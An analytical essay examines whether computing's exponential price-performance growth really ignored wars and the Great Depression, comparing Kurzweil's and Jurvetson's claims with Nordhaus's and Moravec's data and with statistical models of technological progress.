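# Did computing's exponential growth ignore wars and depressions, and would that make it unstoppable?

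## What exactly is claimed about computing, wars and depressions?

In computing, price-performance is the amount of calculation that a fixed sum of money buys, usually measured in calculations per second per $1,000, adjusted for inflation. The American inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil has argued since around 2000 that it rose along a smooth curve throughout the twentieth century. In the best-known form of the argument, two world wars, the Great Depression and the Cold War had no visible effect on the curve. Many readers went further and concluded that no law or treaty could affect it either.

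Kurzweil likes to illustrate the rise from his own life. In Dag Spicer's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), recorded by the Computer History Museum, he recalls that the IBM 7094 he shared with other students at MIT took up half a building and cost tens of millions of dollars. He estimates that the computer in a 2009 mobile phone was a million times cheaper and a thousand times more powerful, so a dollar bought a billion times as much computation.

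Growth of this kind is exponential, meaning the quantity grows by the same factor in each equal period. Its speed is easiest to state as a doubling time. A quantity that doubles every three years grows roughly tenfold in a decade, while one that doubles every year grows roughly a thousandfold.

On an ordinary chart of such a series, the last few doublings are so large that the early decades look flat. Kurzweil therefore uses a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent equal multiples. The step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100, because each is a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude. Steady exponential growth appears on this scale as a straight line, and a change in the growth rate appears as a bend.

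Kurzweil (2001) plotted 49 calculators and computers this way in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, and the line curved upward. He put the doubling time at three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and one year by the time he was writing. He calls this double exponential growth because the rate of growth itself rises exponentially.

People often call Kurzweil's curve Moore's law, but Moore's law covers only the number of components in one kind of hardware. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, observed in the 1970s that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling about every two years. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019, and Koomey (2026), in *What's next for computing?*, finds it "definitely slowing" on data through 2025. The slowdown does not by itself refute Kurzweil, because engineers can also make calculation cheaper through better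 designs, such as having many processors work in parallel.

### Five kinds of hardware, one curve

Kurzweil's curve covers five successive types of hardware, which he calls paradigms. Electromechanical machines, in which electric current drives moving parts, tabulated the 1890 US census. Some computers of the late 1930s and the Second World War used relays, which are switches that an electromagnet opens and closes. Vacuum tubes switched current with no moving parts and so ran much faster. The broadcaster CBS used a tube computer to predict Eisenhower's election victory in 1952. Transistors, used in the computers for the first space launches, switched current in a small piece of solid material. Integrated circuits put many transistors on a single chip, and Moore's law describes only integrated circuits.

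Kurzweil argues that each type of computing technology follows an S-shaped path, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its physical limits. For example, manufacturers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they couldn't make them any smaller and still hold a vacuum, and the industry moved to transistors. In his account, the successive S-curves together form one long exponential. He calls the underlying process the law of accelerating returns, meaning that technology improves exponentially because each generation of tools helps engineers build the next.

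The curve therefore doesn't depend on any single device or company. A maker of tube computers could go bankrupt, or a whole type of hardware could reach its limit, and the curve would continue as long as someone built a better machine for the money. This is largely why it seemed plausible that wars and slumps wouldn't affect it.

### How the wars and the Depression came in

The 2001 essay presents the curve and the law, but Kurzweil never compares the curve with the Depression or either world war in it. He does find it remarkable that a process as chaotic as innovation and competition produces such smooth trends. He discusses recessions only as cycles in the wider economy, and he expects future ones to be shallow and short.

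Shocks had entered the discussion by 2005. *Kurzweil's Law* (Kurzweil, 2005) is a talk to the Long Now Foundation, a San Francisco group that promotes long-term thinking. In a written summary, the host admired how the growth curves "ignore apparent shocks", but the shock was the dot-com boom and bust, and the curve was American e-commerce revenue. Kurzweil discussed the Great Depression the same year in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. He models recessions, including the Depression, as a fairly weak cycle on top of exponential economic growth, after which the economy "snaps back" to where it would have been. This claim is also about the economy rather than computers, and saying that the economy recovered implies that the shock affected it in the meantime.

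Kurzweil gave the version of the claim that people usually have in mind when he spoke to Spicer in the 2009 museum interview. He said that computation per dollar had risen a trillion-fold over the last century and that "it was not affected by any of the things that happened". He saw no evidence that the Great Depression, either World War or the Cold War had affected it, and he called the rise an "inexorable progression".

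Less than three months later, the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson (2009) put the same idea in economic terms. In *Ray Kurzweil's Optimistic Prognosis for Technology*, he showed Kurzweil's chart to an audience at Stanford and said there seemed to be "absolutely no coupling to the economy". Companies had come and gone, he said, but the Depression, the later recessions and both world wars had made no meaningful difference to the path of innovation. He believed that the pace of innovation "is exogenous to the economy", meaning that economic events do not affect it. His evidence from the recession then under way was that university laboratories were "booming like crazy".

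Jurvetson's written versions, which he reissued with longer charts in 2023 and 2024, are more careful than the talk. He acknowledges in them that the sales, profits and fortunes of computer companies may swing wildly, and claims only that wars and depressions don't meaningfully change the long-term trajectory. The 2024 chart drew about eleven million views on X.

Kurzweil has continued to make the claim in talks, several of which LifeArchitect.ai has transcribed under the title *Ray Kurzweil*. In a talk given in March 2023 and released in February 2024, he says that the exponential progression "has never stopped" for World War II, recessions, depressions or any other reason. In March 2025 he told an industry audience in Barcelona that it continues "regardless of whether there is war or peace".

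Meanwhile, the chart behind these sentences had changed. The version in Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) begins in 1939, with the first programmable computers, so it omits the First World War and nearly all of the Great Depression. Kurzweil adds that approximations for earlier electromechanical devices extend the trend back to at least the 1880s, but he does not plot them. In the March 2023 talk, he says that depressions never stopped the progression, but the first machine on the chart he shows is one he dates to 1941.

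The shape of the line is different too. In the 2024 book Kurzweil describes it as roughly straight and gives a current doubling time of about sixteen months, longer than the one year in the 2001 essay. In Barcelona he put the total gain since 1939 at 75 quadrillion-fold, which is about 56 doublings in some 85 years, or one every eighteen months on average. So the newer chart supports a claim of steady exponential growth better than it supports the original claim that doubling times keep getting shorter. This may not matter much for the question about wars, since a shock could dent either kind of curve, but "the curve" means something slightly different in a 2001 quotation than in one from 2025.

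### Three claims in one

These statements combine three claims that need different evidence. The descriptive claim is that the curve shows no dip during the major wars and depressions. The causal claim is that such shocks do not affect the pace of progress. The practical claim is that policy could not change the pace either, so restraint, meaning any deliberate attempt to slow, limit or stop the development of a technology, is futile.

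Kurzweil and Jurvetson both make the descriptive claim, though not in the same strength. Suppose that price-performance doubles every three years and that a war halts all improvement for three years. Several things could happen next:

- Growth resumes at the old rate. Every later machine then arrives three years late, and on a logarithmic chart the line runs parallel to its old course, one doubling lower, for good.
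- Engineers make up the lost ground after the war. The line rejoins its old course and only the years around the war show a dip.
- The war changes the growth rate itself, and the line bends. Statisticians call this a trend break.

Kurzweil's words to Spicer rule out all of these. Jurvetson's more careful version, about the long-term trajectory, rules out a lasting bend but allows a dip that later progress makes up for. It arguably also allows the permanent three-year delay, since the line would have the same slope after the delay as before. Anyone testing the claim has to decide which version to test. Kurzweil's stronger version is much easier to refute, and it is the one people repeat.

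The causal claim that wars and depressions had no effect on computing's growth is stronger than the descriptive claim that growth stayed smooth through them, because a smooth curve can hide large effects that cancel out. A war might take metal and engineers away from civilian factories while increasing funding for military calculating machines. Price-performance could then be close to its earlier trend after the war, even though the war had affected it.

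Jurvetson makes the causal claim outright, since that is what "exogenous" means. Kurzweil also makes it when he says that nothing that happened affected the progression, but this is hard to reconcile with his own theory. In the 2001 essay he writes that the "economic imperative of a competitive marketplace" drives technology forward, and growing expenditure on computing is one of the inputs to his mathematical model. On that theory, a slump deep enough to cut this expenditure should slow the curve. If the curve did not slow, either the slump did not cut spending on computing or the theory leaves something out.

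Kurzweil could reply that failures average out. The summary of *Kurzweil's Law* says that nobody can know the fate of a single project, but the combined behavior of a very large number of them is surprisingly predictable. This works well when projects fail for separate reasons, as when one firm backs the wrong design and its rival does not. It works less well for a depression or a world war, which can hit every project in a country, or in most countries, at the same time. Averaging gives no protection against a common cause, so the reply needs evidence that the great shocks were not a common cause of failure.

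The practical claim has the fewest explicit defenders among the people who made the curve famous. Jurvetson does not make it. He presents the chart to founders and investors as a basis for planning, and in later versions he says the best assumption for a business is that the trend will continue for another twenty years. The word "unstoppable" appears on Stanford's page for his 2009 talk, but in the university's description, not the transcript. Others have read a similar claim into Kurzweil. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes his law as a trend "proving that the Singularity is not just likely but inevitable". The Singularity is Kurzweil's name for a transformation, which he forecasts for around 2045, in which people merge with artificial intelligence and multiply their own intelligence.

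Kurzweil comes closer to the practical claim than Jurvetson does, but with different arguments. He wrote in 2001 that people "would have to repeal capitalism" and every form of economic competition to stop the progression toward more intelligent machines. After the 2005 talk, he predicted that strict American rules on stem-cell research would not slow breakthroughs, because researchers could work overseas or find technical ways around the rules. The first argument depends on economic incentives and the second on researchers' ability to avoid restrictions, so both could be sound even if the wars or the Depression had set computing back by a decade.

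Kurzweil also thinks some restraint can work. He wrote the 2001 essay partly in response to the computer scientist Bill Joy, who had called for relinquishment, which means giving up research into technologies too dangerous to pursue. Kurzweil rejects relinquishing whole fields such as nanotechnology, but he accepts what he calls "fine grained" relinquishment. His example is a proposed guideline under which nanotechnologists would agree not to develop physical entities that can replicate themselves in a natural environment. He also wants regulatory oversight.

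## What is the chart made of, and could it show a dent?

The descriptive claim, that the curve shows no dip during the great wars and depressions, is the easiest of the three to check because Kurzweil published the list of machines behind the curve in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), two years before the essay. The list has 49 entries, each with a name and a date.

Sorted by the dates of the shocks, the entries look like this:

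| Period | Machines on Kurzweil's list |
|---|---|
| 1900–1913 | Analytical Engine (1900), Hollerith Tabulator (1908), Monroe Calculator (1911) |
| 1914–1918 | none |
| 1919–1928 | IBM Tabulator (1919), National Ellis 3000 (1928) |
| 1929–1938 | none |
| 1939–1945 | Zuse 2 (1939), Bell Calculator Model 1 (1940), Zuse 3 (1941), Colossus (1943) |
| 1946–1998 | 40 machines, from ENIAC to a Pentium II PC |

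The chart has no points from the First World War and several from the Second. If the Depression lasted from 1929 to 1939, the chart has one point from it, a German relay computer from 1939.

The points on either side of a gap still give the total gain across it. The National Ellis 3000, a bookkeeping machine, and the Zuse 2 are eleven years apart, and the curve Kurzweil later fitted implies a gain of about 17-fold over those years. If progress had stopped for five of the eleven years and otherwise kept its pace, the gain would have been about fivefold. In principle, someone with good enough figures for the price and speed of both machines could tell the two cases apart. But a standstill followed by a catch-up would end at the same point as steady growth, and no one could tell those apart from two machines, however accurately they were measured.

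### The line and the points

The smooth line people remember is a fitted curve, and it would be smooth whatever had happened in the 1930s. In 1999 Kurzweil used a fourth-order polynomial, a curve with five adjustable numbers. Such a curve can change direction a few times over a century, but it can't dip for five years and recover without distorting the fit everywhere else.

By 2001 Kurzweil had a stiffer formula. If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys and Y is the year, then

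S = 10^(6.00 × 3.4^((Y − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

For 1900, the formula gives 10^−5 calculations per second for each $1,000 of machine, or one every 28 hours. For 2000, it gives 10^9.4, or about 2.5 billion per second, a gain of 14.4 orders of magnitude over the century. The implied doubling time falls steadily, from about four years in 1900 to a little over one year in 2000. Kurzweil used the formula again in the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. It has no term that could represent a war or a slump, so any effect of the wars could appear only in the individual data points.

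The line's curvature also seems to be partly a matter of judgment. In 1999 Kurzweil wrote that he got a nearly straight line with a slight upward bend. Two years later, again using 49 machines, he described double exponential growth.

### Famous machines and best machines

Kurzweil calls the machines on his list "notable" in the book and "famous" in the essay, but he doesn't say that each was the best of its date.

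Kurzweil's list is also a small sample. *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers* (2016) revisits two surveys by Kenneth Knight, who collected the speed and rental price of early computers. The first survey covers 225 computers available between 1944 and 1963, while Kurzweil's list has 18 machines from those years. The list has only five machines from the 39 years before 1939.

Choosing machines by fame tends to leave out mediocre ones from bad years, because people usually remember a machine for being first at something or much better than its rivals. A bad stretch would then leave a gap in the list instead of a low point on the chart. The gaps from 1911 to 1919 and from 1928 to 1939 could be examples, although they may only mean Kurzweil wasn't much interested in tabulators and bookkeeping machines.

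In his 2024 book, Kurzweil states a stricter rule and plots the "best achieved" price-performance. Jurvetson does much the same in his versions, and says that thousands of invisible dots lie below the line. A chart of frontier machines, those with the best price-performance at a given date, hides setbacks for a different reason.

Suppose builders in Germany, Britain and the United States each double their price-performance every three years, and a war closes the German workshops for good. If the best machine is American, the war doesn't affect the frontier. If the best machine is German and 20 percent ahead of the next one, the frontier loses about nine months of progress and then advances at the old rate. In either case German computing has ended, but the chart changes by no more than about the width of a dot. The frontier stalls only if everyone who might have taken the lead loses time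 at once.

The effect grows with the number of builders. If there were only one or two laboratories, closing or bombing one could delay progress at the frontier for years, whereas with fifty it would take something close to a worldwide stoppage. Of Kurzweil's four machines from 1939 to 1945, two came from Germany and one each from the United States and Britain, so even that small field had some redundancy.

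A series of records also can't go down. If every builder in the world brought out worse machines for a decade, the record would stay flat until someone beat it. That is fine for an investor like Jurvetson, who wants to know what the best computer in the world will cost in ten years, but it matters a good deal if the question is whether wars and depressions hurt the people who built computers.

Kurzweil explains that the 2024 chart starts late because he included only programmable computers, to keep the machines as comparable as possible. This restriction is sensible and improves the chart, but it also removes most of the hard cases.

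### An engine nobody built

The first of the 49 points on Kurzweil's chart is the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that the English mathematician Charles Babbage designed in the nineteenth century. The chart places it at 1900, although Babbage died in 1871. The economist William Nordhaus notes in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) that nobody built either of Babbage's engines during his lifetime, so the curve begins with a machine that had no measured speed or price.

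In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), the Finnish researcher Ilkka Tuomi argued that people were applying Moore's law far beyond the assumptions Moore started from. In a later exchange with Kurzweil, he criticized the data behind the century-long chart, including the placement of the Analytical Engine. Kurzweil replied that removing two of the points hardly changes the trend.

The reply is good for the trend over the whole century. Of the 49 machines, 44 date from 1939 or later, and these largely determine the slope of any line fitted to the set. Removing one or two of the earliest machines would barely change that slope.

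This reply is a much weaker defense of the claim about shocks, because testing that claim requires a trend before each shock to compare with what came after. Kurzweil has three machines from before the First World War. Without the Analytical Engine he has two, a tabulator and a desk calculator made three years apart. They are so different that the growth rate between them is very weak evidence of where the industry was heading in 1914.

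Tuomi's kind of objection also applies to machines that did exist. The Zuse computers, Colossus and ENIAC were one-off projects, so they had a construction cost but no market price. Pricing the Zuse computers also requires converting wartime reichsmarks into dollars. The choice of date matters too, because a designer may finish a machine years after settling its design. At a three-year doubling time, dating a machine three years late has the same effect on the chart as halving its speed.

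### Where the numbers come from

Several other people have drawn charts like Kurzweil's, but many of them used the same data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had each collected their own. The best-known collection is by the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose book *ROBOT* (Moravec, 1998) plots the computing power per $1,000 of 150 machines from 1900 to 1997. He credits students in a 1994 computer architecture class at New York University with the figures for 1987 to 1994.

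*Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm*, the source list for the 2005 version of Kurzweil's chart, includes Moravec's data alongside web chronologies of computer history, articles from *BYTE* and *PC Magazine*, and a few printed histories. In *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), the research group AI Impacts reports that Nordhaus took much of his data from Moravec, as did Koh and Magee, whose dataset other researchers later extended. For further work, the group suggested checking Moravec's figures, since so many people reuse them.

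The datasets agree fairly well from the 1940s on. AI Impacts found that instructions per second per dollar grew tenfold every five to six years in each of the three studies that measured it or something close to it. The datasets disagree about earlier decades. Kurzweil's formula implies a gain of about 6,000-fold between 1900 and 1940. Moravec describes a thousandfold gain in the speed of calculation over the same forty years. In the extended version of Koh and Magee's data, AI Impacts finds a tenfold gain every twenty years, which would be a hundredfold over that period. *The Progress of Computing*, an earlier draft by Nordhaus, puts the gain at perhaps tenfold over the whole century before the Second World War.

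Estimates of the trend differ by a factor of several hundred over a period that includes both the First World War and the Depression. This makes it hard to establish that the trend was steady and that neither shock disturbed it.

The machines on Moravec's chart are scattered at any given date. He notes in the caption that the scatter shrank in the 1990s, probably because stiffer competition squeezed out poor machines more quickly. So the scatter was wider in the earlier decades, which are the ones that matter here.

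### What counts as one calculation?

The vertical axis shows calculations per second, but what counts as a calculation changes from machine to machine. For a desk calculator from 1911, it is roughly an addition, and the speed depends on how fast a clerk can press the keys. For a computer of the 1960s, it is an instruction, which might add two numbers or only move one from place to place. In recent versions of the chart, it can be an operation on 8-bit numbers, which can take only 256 values.

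Even for a single machine, the choice of performance measure can matter more than a depression would. ENIAC, the American tube computer completed at the end of the Second World War, could do about 5,000 additions a second but only a few hundred multiplications. Its point on the chart could move by an order of magnitude depending on which operation is counted. Nordhaus uses a weighted mixture of additions and multiplications, while Knight used some thirty characteristics of each computer. Both methods are reasonable, but they give different answers, and nobody can run a modern benchmark on the Monroe Calculator. The usual unit for later machines, millions of instructions per second (MIPS), didn't come into general use until the 1980s, so MIPS figures for much older machines are reconstructions.

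The measured growth rate also depends on the unit. AI Impacts reports that in 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom measured computers' price-performance in two units. It grew tenfold every 5.6 years in MIPS (millions of instructions per second) per dollar, but every 7.7 years when measured in floating-point operations, which are arithmetic on numbers with a movable decimal point. Over sixty years, the first rate gives almost eleven orders of magnitude of growth and the second fewer than eight.

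Modern hardware has the same problem. The top right point in Jurvetson's *Moore's Law over 120 Years* (2016) is a new NVIDIA graphics card, and he mentions that his son could get between 11 and 44 trillion integer calculations per second out of it. The range is fourfold probably because the card does 8-bit arithmetic about four times as fast as 32-bit arithmetic. Jurvetson's 2024 chart goes further, ending with chips designed for the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks use.

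Kurzweil's 2001 essay contains the largest change of unit, which he discloses. From 2000 on, his projection counts neural-connection calculations, the simple operations needed to imitate the connections between brain cells. He estimates that these are at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary calculations, a difference he equates to about six years of progress at the rate of the time. The change affects his forecast, not the war years, but it shows how far a choice of unit can shift the curve.

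This need not be a serious problem for the century as a whole, since a factor of ten or even a hundred is small next to a factor of 10^14. But it is a problem for anyone looking for dents, because the definition of a calculation shifted most between 1928 and 1946, when clerks pressing keys gave way to relays and then tubes running programs. The Depression and the Second World War should have left their marks in those same years.

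### How big would a dent be?

If a shock stopped all progress worldwide for five years and growth then resumed at its old rate, a doubling time of three years would mean 5/3 doublings were lost. Later machines would be worse than they would otherwise have been by a factor of 2^(5/3), which is about 3.2, or half an order of magnitude.

Kurzweil's fitted curve rises 14.4 orders of magnitude over the twentieth century. A dent of half an order of magnitude is about 3.5 percent of that rise, or 3.5 millimeters on a chart ten centimeters tall, which is roughly the size of the dots. On Jurvetson's 2024 chart, which covers 21 orders of magnitude, the dent would be less than 2.5 millimeters deep at the same chart height.

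A five-year halt is also an extreme case, since nobody thinks that every laboratory and workshop shut between 1929 and 1934. A more realistic shock might halve the rate of progress for five years, which would lower the curve by a factor of about 1.8 and make a dent less than two millimeters deep. The dent would also be smaller if growth before 1940 was as slow as some of the datasets suggest. At a factor of ten every twenty years, even a complete five-year halt would lower the curve by only about the same factor.

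The uncertainties are at least as large as this. Counting additions rather than multiplications can change ENIAC's value on the chart by a factor of ten, and a three-year error in a date is equivalent to a factor of two. A dent of this size could easily go unnoticed in the data, and one badly estimated machine could just as easily produce a dip as large. So we can't tell from Kurzweil's chart whether the Depression slowed computing.

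Some shocks would still have been big enough to show on the chart. Ten years without any progress would have left machines a full order of magnitude behind, or seven millimeters on the chart, which a careful reader might spot in a period with plenty of machines. A lasting change in the growth rate would be obvious. If the Depression had permanently lengthened the doubling time from three years to six, machines would have been about three and a half orders of magnitude behind by 1998, a quarter of the chart's height, and the line would bend clearly downward around 1930. It has no such bend, and if anything it gets steeper in the following decades. The chart therefore supports Jurvetson's careful version of the claim, which is about the long-term trajectory, but Kurzweil's stronger version needs far finer data.

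### Shocks that never wear off

A straight-looking line also doesn't rule out lasting damage from shocks. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), by the Oxford researchers J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond, treats the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift, a model in which shocks can do lasting damage without making the line look ragged. Farmer and Lafond tested the model on historical data for 66 technologies, including transistors and solar panels.

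The model is simple. Let y be the logarithm of price-performance (Farmer and Lafond use cost, which only reverses the sign). Each year

y(this year) = y(last year) + μ + n

where μ is the drift, the average yearly improvement, and n is that year's luck, which may be good or bad. The important feature is that each year starts from wherever the last one ended. Nothing pulls y back toward an earlier line. If a war costs half an order of magnitude, every later value is half an order lower than it would have been, forever.

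The alternative is a fixed trend line with scatter around it, so a bad year doesn't affect the next year's value. This is closer to how Kurzweil thinks about the wider economy, which he says snaps back after a recession.

Over a century the two models produce similar charts, because the drift adds up faster than the luck. After T years the drift has contributed μ × T, while the typical size of the accumulated luck grows only with the square root of T, since good and bad years partly cancel. As an illustration, if the doubling time is three years, μ is 0.1 orders of magnitude a year, and luck might typically move each year's result by 0.15 orders in either direction. In a single year luck would then matter more than drift, but over a century the drift would come to 10 orders of magnitude and the luck typically to 1.5. The average doubling time for the century would usually be between about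 2.6 and 3.5 years, and on a logarithmic chart the result would look like a fairly regular line that wanders a little.

With the same numbers, random variation over five years typically adds up to about a third of an order of magnitude. A five-year standstill would leave computing half an order of magnitude below the trend, which is only one and a half times that variation. Even without wars or depressions, a shortfall that large would occur in about one five-year period in fifteen.

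Detecting a shock also requires estimating the drift from earlier data, which adds error. In the simple form of Farmer and Lafond's model, if K is the typical size of a year's random change and a forecaster has m years of past data, the variance of a forecast τ years ahead is K² × (τ + τ²/m). The first term comes from future random changes and the second from uncertainty about the drift. For a forecast made in 1914 for 1919, with data from one machine for every year since 1900, the typical error would be about 0.4 orders of magnitude. Even with that much data, a five-year standstill would be hard to tell from ordinary forecast error, and Kurzweil has three machines from 1900 to 1914 instead of fourteen or fifteen.

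Farmer and Lafond found that their model fits real technologies better if part of each surprise carries over into the next year. Their typical estimate for that part is 0.63, so a setback grows to about 1.6 times its initial size by the end of the following year. The loss is permanent in this version too.

The size of the permanent loss also depends on why it lasts. In the random walk, a shock that lowers the curve by a factor of three leaves it lower by a factor of three from then on. The loss could be worse under Kurzweil's own theory. If each generation of tools helps to build the next, a five-year halt might delay all later progress in computing by five years. Because his curve keeps steepening, the same delay would lower it by a larger factor as time passes. According to his formula, computers that were five years behind in 2000 would deliver about a sixteenth as much computing per dollar.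 The chart would still look smooth, because readers have no chart of a world without the halt to compare it with.

So the line could look regular whether wars and depressions set computing back several years permanently, set it back temporarily, or never affected it. To tell these cases apart, a statistician would want comparable machines from nearly every year for some decades before and after each shock. Kurzweil's list has five machines for the years before 1939, including one that had not been built.

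## Did the Great Depression interrupt a steady trend?

The main studies of early computing disagree about whether there was a steady trend to interrupt. On Kurzweil's fitted curve, $1,000 of machinery did one calculation roughly every four and a half minutes in 1929 and one every 21 seconds in 1939, a 13-fold gain in a decade of mostly depressed years. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, probably the most careful attempt to price early calculating machines, William Nordhaus found that the cost of a calculation barely changed from the middle of the nineteenth century to the mid-1940s. If Nordhaus is right, there was hardly any progress for the Depression to interrupt.

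### How Nordhaus priced a calculation

The study covers 253 devices, from nineteenth-century calculators to the personal computers of 2006, and compares each with a person working by hand. Someone who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80 seconds has one unit of computing power. A machine with ten units does the same work ten times as fast.

No single test works for both an adding machine and a modern computer, so Nordhaus linked several together. For machines up to about 1944, he mainly used the time needed for an addition. For those from the Second World War to about 1975, he used a formula by Kenneth Knight that also counts memory, word length and the time spent getting data in and out. For later machines, he used scores on standard sets of programs.

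A chain like this could drift badly over a trillion-fold gain. As a check, Nordhaus had a colleague run 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions on a Dell computer. The direct comparison with hand calculation gave 4.7 × 10^11 units, and the chained index gave 4.1 × 10^11. These results are close, but they only test the two ends of the chain, and the 1930s are in the middle.

For cost, Nordhaus spread the price of each machine over its working life, with interest at 10 percent a year, depreciation at 10 percent, and 2,000 hours of use a year:

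cost per hour = price × (0.10 + 0.10) / 2,000 + running costs

Running costs matter a great deal for early machines. On this formula, a Burroughs adding machine that sold for $359 in 1905 cost about 3.6 cents an hour. A Burroughs booklet of 1909 put a clerk's pay at eight dollars a week, or about 16 cents an hour for a 50-hour week, so most of the cost of a calculation was the clerk's pay. The machine was still a good buy, because by the company's own figures it let the clerk add up a column in a minute and a half instead of nine minutes.

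The early evidence is thin. Nordhaus, with help from Eric Weese at Yale, collected performance data on 32 technologies from before 1940, but he considered the price and performance data reasonably reliable for only 12 of them.

### A flat line, then a steep one

To estimate the trend, Nordhaus fitted a series of straight lines, joined end to end, to the logarithm of cost for 235 of the devices. Statisticians call this a spline regression. It has the form

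ln(cost) = a + b₀ × year + b₁ × (years since 1945) + b₂ × (years since 1955) + …

where each "years since" term stays at zero until its date arrives. The estimate of b₀ is −0.006, so before 1945 the cost fell by 0.6 percent a year. The estimate of b₁ is −0.445, and adding the two gives a fall of 45.1 percent a year for the following decade. These are continuously compounded rates, so 45.1 percent means that a calculation costing $1.00 one year cost about 64 cents the next. The halving times below follow from Nordhaus's rates.

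| Period | Fall in cost per year (percent, continuously compounded) | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6 | about 115 years |
| 1945–1955 | 45.1 | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 42.5 | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 36.3 | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 21.6 | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 74.3 | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8 | 1.1 years |

The estimate for the years before 1945 has a standard error of 1.0 percentage points, so the 95 percent range runs from a fall of about 2.6 percent a year to a rise of about 1.4 percent. The data are therefore consistent with no progress.

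Nordhaus tested for the most likely date of a single trend break and found 1944, though the neighboring years fit nearly as well. Explaining that timing requires studying the war more than the Depression.

He also compared the typical machine of each era with that of the next. This method puts the fall in cost between the late nineteenth century and 1900–1939 at 1.1 percent a year, slightly faster than the regression but still very slow. (His table of typical costs has a figure for the 1950s that looks a hundred times too high, apparently a misprint, but the growth rates he reports are consistent with the lower figure.)

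The trend was not steady after 1945 either. Progress in the fastest decade was more than three times as fast as in the slowest, and Nordhaus couldn't establish the timing or the cause of the slowdown he found between 1960 and 1979. Because the rate of progress can change a lot without a depression, it is harder to tell whether a depression caused a particular change.

The regression uses one slope for the whole period before 1945, so it can't show whether progress slowed in the 1930s compared with the 1920s.

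### Thirteenfold or six percent?

The estimates of progress before the war partly measure different things. Kurzweil's 6,000-fold gain between 1900 and 1940 is in computing per dollar. *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* (Moravec, 1998) gives a thousandfold gain for the same years, but in speed alone. Nordhaus's factor of ten is a rough judgment about general capability, comparing a skilled clerk with the mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s.

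The definitions explain only part of the difference, because Moravec and Nordhaus disagree even about speed. In Nordhaus's index, the best machines before the Second World War were between 10 and 100 times as fast as a person working by hand. In the earlier draft of his study, *The Progress of Computing*, the first machine to reach 1,000 times the speed of hand calculation is Colossus, in 1943.

The damage the Depression could have done depends largely on which estimate of the trend is used. By Kurzweil's formula, a complete standstill from 1929 to 1939 would have left computing 13 times worse than it would otherwise have been. By Nordhaus's estimate, computing improved only about 1.06-fold in ten normal years, so a complete standstill would have left it about 6 percent worse. Even at the upper end of his 95 percent range, the normal gain for the decade is about 1.3-fold. A loss that small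 would hardly matter, and it would be impossible to find in data on machines of the 1930s.

### Why the datasets disagree

The draft helps to explain the disagreement because it includes figures for each machine. The table shows the cost of one unit of computing power in 1996 dollars, for the machine alone and then with running costs included. (The absolute figures depend on the draft's units, so only the ratios between rows are informative.)

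| Machine | Year | Machine only | With running costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burroughs Model 9 | 1905 | 634 | 3,620 |
| Adding Tabulator | 1907 | 511 | 889 |
| Victor Model 110 | 1919 | 117 | 5,590 |
| IBM Tabulator | 1919 | 96,100 | 141,000 |
| National-Ellis 3000 | 1928 | 45,400 | 76,600 |
| IBM Type 601 | 1933 | 1,580 | 2,480 |
| Marchant Model M | 1935 | 613 | 9,250 |
| Zuse Z2 | 1939 | 6,430 | 10,400 |

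Three of these machines are on Kurzweil's list: the IBM Tabulator, the National-Ellis 3000 and the Zuse Z2. From the Tabulator to the Z2, the cost of the machine alone fell about 15-fold in twenty years. The Burroughs, Victor and Marchant desk machines, which are not on his list, made no such progress. A unit of computing power from a Marchant in 1935 cost almost the same as one from a Burroughs in 1905.

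The two machines from 1919 show how much the choice of machines matters. Based on the figures in *The Progress of Computing*, a dollar spent on the Victor, a $100 adding machine, bought about 800 times as much computing power as a dollar spent on the $20,000 IBM Tabulator. The comparison is a little unfair to IBM, because a tabulator read punched cards while the Victor needed a clerk to enter every number. But the Victor is still ahead by a factor of 25 after running costs are included.

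The figure for the IBM Tabulator also looks doubtful. Nordhaus's draft has no adding speed for it and gives it about a fiftieth of the power of the Adding Tabulator from twelve years earlier. The National-Ellis 3000 has no recorded speed either, and its price and power are identical to those of a Burroughs machine listed for the following year, so one entry may have been copied from the other. Nordhaus began with Moravec's data, which he found poorly documented and sometimes wrong, so these may be figures he couldn't replace. If so, some of the steep pre-war rise on Kurzweil's chart comes from early machines that were poor value or poorly measured.

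These machines differ so much that the Depression's apparent effect depends largely on which two are compared. Computing became about seven times cheaper between 1928 and 1939 if we compare the National-Ellis 3000 with the Zuse Z2, but about four times more expensive between 1933 and 1939 if we compare the IBM Type 601 with the same Zuse.

Even the frontier machines don't follow a steady trend. With running costs included, the Adding Tabulator of 1907 had the lowest cost of any machine in the draft until 1942, when the American physicist John Atanasoff's experimental tube computer had a lower one. If only the cost of the machine is counted, the Victor of 1919 had the lowest until Colossus in 1943. On either measure, the lowest cost didn't fall during the Depression, but it hadn't fallen in the 1920s either.

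### What the flat line leaves out

Part of the flatness comes from how desk machines worked. *The Progress of Computing* gives the Burroughs, the Victor and the Marchant the same speed, 0.3 additions a second, presumably because a clerk could only enter numbers so fast. As wages rose, each addition became more expensive even if the machine was just as good. This is probably why the cost including running costs rises from 3,620 to 9,250 between the Burroughs and the Marchant. It may also be why the draft's pre-1940 trend has the opposite sign from the published one, with costs rising by 1.5 percent a year. The standard error is 1.1, so this trend is again indistinguishable from no change.

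Kurzweil's measure leaves out the clerk's wages, which is reasonable for tracking the progress of hardware. Nordhaus's measure includes them, so it is better for an office manager in 1935, who had to pay for both the machine and the clerk.

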